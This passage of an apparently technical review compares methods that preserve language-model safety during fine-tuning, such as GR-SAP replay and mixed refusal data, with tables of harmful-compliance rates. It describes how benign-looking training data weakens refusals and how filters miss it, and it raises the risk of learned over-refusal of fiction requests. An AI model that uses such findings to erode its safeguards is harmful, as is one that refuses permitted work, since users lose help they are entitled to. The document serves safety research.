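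In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) propose using the model itself to produce substitute alignment data when a firm can't get the original. The model generates requests for each of 38 safety topics, such as theft or privacy violations, and then answers them. Filters remove duplicates, irrelevant requests and unusually predictable or garbled text. A classifier checks the answers, and the model replaces the unsafe ones with refusals.

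The firm then trains on a mixture with a share $r$ of these examples. This is equivalent to Chen and colleagues' penalised loss with $\lambda = r/(1-r)$, so the default of 10% gives $\lambda = 1/9$. Fang and colleagues use Chen and colleagues' first theorem to argue that the method protects safety as long as the substitute is close to the original data. By the chain rule, the distance between the two datasets splits into a difference between their prompts and a difference between their answers:

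$$D_{KL}(C_s\mid\hat C) = D_{KL}(D_s\mid\hat D) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\,D_{KL}\big(\mu_s(\cdot\mid x)\mid P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $C_s$ is the original alignment data, $\hat C$ is the substitute, and the other symbols mean the same as in the theorem, except that $P_\theta$ is now the model before fine-tuning.

Fang and colleagues call the first difference minimal and the second negligible, but their measurements don't support those descriptions. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the generated prompts scored 0.46 against the original prompts of OLMo-2, the only model tested whose alignment data are public. Three public safety datasets scored lower, from 0.25 to 0.32, but 0.46 is still far from a match. The researchers infer from the general abilities of language models that the second difference is small.

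They fine-tuned four models on each of five tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, sentence completion, pronoun resolution and medical questions. These are the average shares of harmful replies on four safety test sets. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets, from which Fang and colleagues kept only replies labelled safe:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Task data only | With Aegis | With BeaverTails | With generated data |
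|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 31.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 16.4% | 11.8% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.3% | 45.5% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

The generated data lowered every model's rate to below its level before fine-tuning. Task accuracy usually changed by about a point or less. The main exceptions were for Mistral, whose accuracy on pronoun resolution fell from 82% to 73%, with large differences between runs.

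All four models ended up safer than they began, which suggests that the method does more than preserve alignment. For Llama-3-8B, nearly all the benefit came from teaching the model to refuse requests that it had previously answered. Without any safety data, 6.3% of its responses were harmful. Adding safety data with the model's own unfiltered answers reduced this to 5.9%, removing the unsafe answers reduced it to 5.0%, and replacing them with refusals reduced it to 0.6%.

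This makes over-refusal important, but Fang and colleagues did not measure it. Their example of a potentially hazardous answer is Llama-3 agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. If refusals replace answers like that, the model may learn to refuse other fiction requests as well. The mathematics and medical questions in the task data share little context with such requests, so they wouldn't provide examples of answering them.

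BeaverTails instead raised the harmful share for three of the four models, about fivefold for Llama-3-8B. Fang and colleagues attribute this to noisy data. But many BeaverTails replies may also be safe, helpful answers to prompts the model would have refused. If so, the increase would be expected under Wang and colleagues' account of the refusal-to-compliance transition.

More replay was not always better either. On WildJailbreak, Llama-3-8B's harmful share after training on school mathematics was 0.9% with 10% generated data but 8.1% with 30%. Under Chen and colleagues' bound, harm should fall as the share of generated data rises, because a higher share means a higher penalty. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much generated data adds noise. Their mix of data may also have changed. They balance revised refusals with ordinary safe answers when they have enough of both, but fewer than 10%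 of the generated answers needed revising, so a larger sample could run out of revised refusals.

### Can refusals in the same mixture protect against the damage?

Most of these methods train a model to answer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Wang and colleagues found that such training can weaken refusals if the model would have refused those harmless prompts before training. Their dataset contained no refusals of harmful requests, whereas contrast pairs and mixed training include many.

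The control runs by Gupta and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence. They compared the mixed data with an equal amount of plain harmless data, and tested the models on two further sets of harmful prompts. ClearHarm contains requests that are clearly harmful, and the WildGuardMix prompts have attack-like framing:

| Training data | ClearHarm, 8B | WildGuardMix, 8B | ClearHarm, 3B | WildGuardMix, 3B |
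|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 3.2% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Plain harmless only | 8.1% | 5.0% | 16.6% | 8.2% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Random half, mixed | 0.0% | 4.4% | 1.7% | 3.8% |

Training on harmless examples alone raised harmful compliance in all four columns. In the mixed runs, where half the examples were harmless, compliance was lower than before training in seven of eight cases. The exception was the 8B model with a random half, where it rose from 3.2% to 4.4%. Gupta and colleagues write that the mixed models stay well below the original on all three safety sets. That is wrong for this run and overstated for the other 8B run, where compliance was only slightly lower, at 2.9%.

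These results suggest that refusals in the mixture prevent most of the damage, but the harmless-only control used plain prompts, not lookalikes, so it doesn't show how much damage the lookalikes would have done alone. The lookalikes were also mild by Wang and colleagues' standard. Before training, the 8B model refused in only 17.5% of its sampled replies to them, and Gupta and colleagues discarded prompts that it refused every time.

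The other papers leave similar gaps. In the contrast-pair experiments, refusals of harmful prompts fell by only 3 to 4 points, but Qwen had refused few political prompts to begin with, so it had little refusal to unlearn, like the base models that Lu and colleagues trained. The loss also tied Qwen's harmless answers to those of the original model.

Including refusals in the training data doesn't always fully prevent harmful compliance. In Xue and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, replacing Alpaca with the triggers raised harmful compliance, even though the training also rewarded harmless responses to harmful prompts. A stricter test would keep the prompts and helpful answers from Wang and colleagues' dataset and vary how many matching harmful requests, paired with refusals, are added to the training data.

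### What a developer has to know in advance

The methods require different knowledge before training begins:

| Data | What the developer must already have or know |
|---|---|
| Trigger-matched examples | The harmful prompts used in refusal training |
| Contrast pairs | The topic, and which requests within it to refuse |
| Contrastive refinement | A group of harmful prompts and a group of lookalikes |
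| Attack-like harmless prompts | The kinds of framing that attacks use |
| Format-matched safety data | The format of the user's task |
| Replayed alignment data | A list of safety topics |
| Good answers against context confusion | The domain in which the model would give bad advice |

Format is the easiest to identify, because a provider can read it from the data a customer uploads. The affected domain is the hardest to identify. Bakman and colleagues needed at most 50 good answers to stop context confusion, but they had chosen the test domain themselves. A firm that trains a model on farming advice may not think of adding examples about equal treatment at work. The 38 topics in GR-SAP include discriminatory behaviour and stereotypes, but not farming.

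Lists of topics also limit what the model can learn. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that the election category of Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, covers only false information about electoral systems and processes. A method that relies on this classifier to label its data couldn't teach a model to refuse targeted political manipulation.

Filtering the training data for harmful content doesn't solve the problem. The classifier Llama Guard flagged nothing in Wang and colleagues' SafeOff data but flagged 0.6% of the ordinary Alpaca examples. Filtering with it would have removed examples from Alpaca, the safer dataset, and none from SafeOff, the more damaging one. The farming advice in Bakman and colleagues' experiment would also pass such a filter.

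A provider could instead check how often the original model refuses the prompts in a customer's dataset, and whether the dataset also contains refusals in similar contexts. This check would have flagged SafeOff but missed the damaging Alpaca subset that He and colleagues selected, because the original model already answered almost all the prompts in that subset.
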